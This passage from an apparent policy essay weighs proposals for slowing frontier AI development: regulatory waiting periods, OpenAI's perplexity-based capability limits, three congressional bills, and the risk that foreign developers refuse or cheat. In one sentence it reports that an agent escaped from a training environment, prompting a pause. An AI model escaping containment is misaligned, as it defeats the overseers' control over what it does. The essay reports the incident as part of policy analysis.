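This would deal with the weakest link domestically without reducing the number of developers. The government could block training and internal use as well as sales, so a careless company couldn't escape the rule by keeping its model private. Amodei wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also supports giving regulators the power to block or deter dangerous deployments, but warns against making their powers too broad. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions: states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that followed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

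The effect of the speed limit is probably modest. In Lifland's model, it delays full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. All these figures are highly uncertain.

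Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than wait for a model to reach a danger level and argue about whether its safeguards are good enough. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge a safety case. Still, he agrees that the government should be able to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

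### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that all laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents competition as useful, partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power, so the proposal would keep many developers and restrain them all. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

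OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always assigns the right word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. Companies can calculate perplexity with little compute, and two companies can compare models if they use the same text and count words in the same way.

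The measure is a doubtful basis for a binding limit, though, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised this problem within days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would encourage laboratories to use more reinforcement learning.

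The proposal is also unfinished. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or give a penalty for refusing. Altman and Brockman do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They argue for a shared rule on the grounds that OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment.

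### The bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it adds or leaves out |
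|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

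The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's outline and is the only one of the three that would let the government control the pace. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is as long as the whole takeoff in Gan's main racing scenario. The MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release is strongest against misuse, but by itself it would do little about an accident during internal testing, like OpenAI's in July.

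Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), which should help these proposals. But Trump, who has resisted new safety rules, could veto them.

### When a developer abroad refuses or lies

Every one of these plans is weakest outside the United States.

| Proposal | If a foreign developer refuses | If a developer lies |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No consequence, and no foreign developer signed | Auditors may notice at a company that signed, but there is no legal penalty |
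| Amodei's principles | Export controls on chips slow it down while the United States seeks an agreement with China | Embedded evaluators could notice at home, but not abroad without a treaty |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Not settled | Not settled |
| Federal bills | Regulators could try to keep its models out of the United States, but couldn't stop it training them | Government tests could catch some lies at home |

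OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, proposes linking national and international standards, with common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. That could help honest governments act together, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to inspect a laboratory whose government refuses.

A calculation shows how much one developer's refusal matters. Suppose there are ten developers: eight careful ones, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and two careless ones, each with a 20% chance. One of the careless developers is abroad. Failures are independent, and nobody can contain them. A common rule lowers a careless developer's chance to 3% if the developer obeys it. Licensing leaves three careful companies, and a merger leaves one careful project.

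| Response | Chance of catastrophe if everyone obeys | If the careless foreign developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Common rule | 13.2% | 28.4% |
| Three licences | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| One merged project | 1.0% | 20.8% |

If everyone obeys, having fewer developers is far safer than having ten under a common rule. If one careless developer abroad refuses, most of the remaining danger comes from that developer whatever the others do, and the gap between a merger and a common rule shrinks to under eight points. In that case, the rule would be as safe as the merger if having more developers let others stop about 29% of all failures and a merged project could stop none. With full obedience, they would have to stop about 93%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the merged project, which would own all the West's computing power and might itself be good at stopping failures.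 It also leaves out the risk that someone seizes power, which counts against the merger.

This is close to the AI Futures Project's main objection to Amodei. Lifland reads him as believing that careful choices and a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. The project thinks that learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are perhaps four to six months behind the leaders. A 60-to-90-day waiting period could use up most of that lead before AI was able to do nearly all white-collar work.

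The third step of Amodei's plan is to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and he welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Some people say the United States can't be cautious because of China. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, Amodei's answer is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on export controls for that reason. This is a good defence of precautions that delay development by a few months, but it doesn't answer the claim that safety needs years.

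Lifland proposes instead that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and would try to slow China down. The plan works only if the United States can tell that negotiations have failed before its lead is gone. The United States would also have to give up some of that lead before knowing whether it will get anything in return.

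A developer that lies about following a common standard is worse than one that openly refuses to follow it, because the others slow down while the liar doesn't. If honest companies work at half speed and a cheat works at full speed for six months before anyone notices, the cheat gains three months on them. A cheat that started two months behind would then be a month ahead. More frequent inspections can reduce that gain. Limits on computing power also help, since a large data centre is harder to hide than a better training method. Neither measure works in a country that doesn't let inspectors in or report what its chips are doing.

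### Who gains from a slowdown?

Cory Doctorow, a writer known for criticizing technology monopolies, argues that coordinated slowing protects the leading companies, and Hanley and Rao make a similar objection. The objection is serious because competition law usually calls an agreement among competitors to produce less a cartel. Leading companies that slowed down together could spend less on research, keep their customers and help write standards that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that the executive calling for a slower pace runs the company that is winning.

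In Gan's model, the common rule maximizes the laboratories' combined value, as a cartel would, but it also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. A slowdown can enrich the leaders and still be very good for everyone else. Their profit doesn't settle whether to slow down, but it is a reason for outsiders to set the terms.

The strength of the objection depends on the rule. Licences and mergers keep newcomers out directly. Audits keep them out indirectly, because they cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. A programme costing $50 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $100 million. A law can avoid most of this by covering only near-frontier systems, or by having the government pay for the tests. By contrast, a limit on the most capable models slows the leader first and lets the companies below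 it catch up. If Congress sets that limit, with penalties and public hearings, the companies don't have to make a private deal.

OpenAI says its safety talks with Anthropic and Google need no exemption from competition law. That position is easier to accept while the companies are comparing tests than it would be if they agreed on how fast to develop AI.

Chinese critics call coordinated slowing a Cold War tactic. They have some grounds, since Amodei's essay combines a slower pace with limits on China's access to chips and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. From Beijing's point of view, the United States is not offering restraint if it slows only as far as its lead allows while working to extend that lead.

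His supporters can reply that the proposed law would bind American companies whether or not China agreed, and that an AI system nobody can control would be as dangerous to China as to the United States. But Chinese officials have no way to check that American laboratories are obeying, and they would be foolish to accept a company's assurance that it is holding back, so they would need inspections in both countries.

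Export controls complicate any such deal. They are the main pressure the United States can put on a developer that refuses, but they are also the best evidence for the Cold War reading. Parekh says Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have been on opposite sides all year over China and open models. A government could partly reconcile these controls with a deal by offering to sell chips only to data centres that accept inspection. Chinese developers would then have something to gain from joining a common rule. The offer would become less attractive as China learned to make comparable chips.
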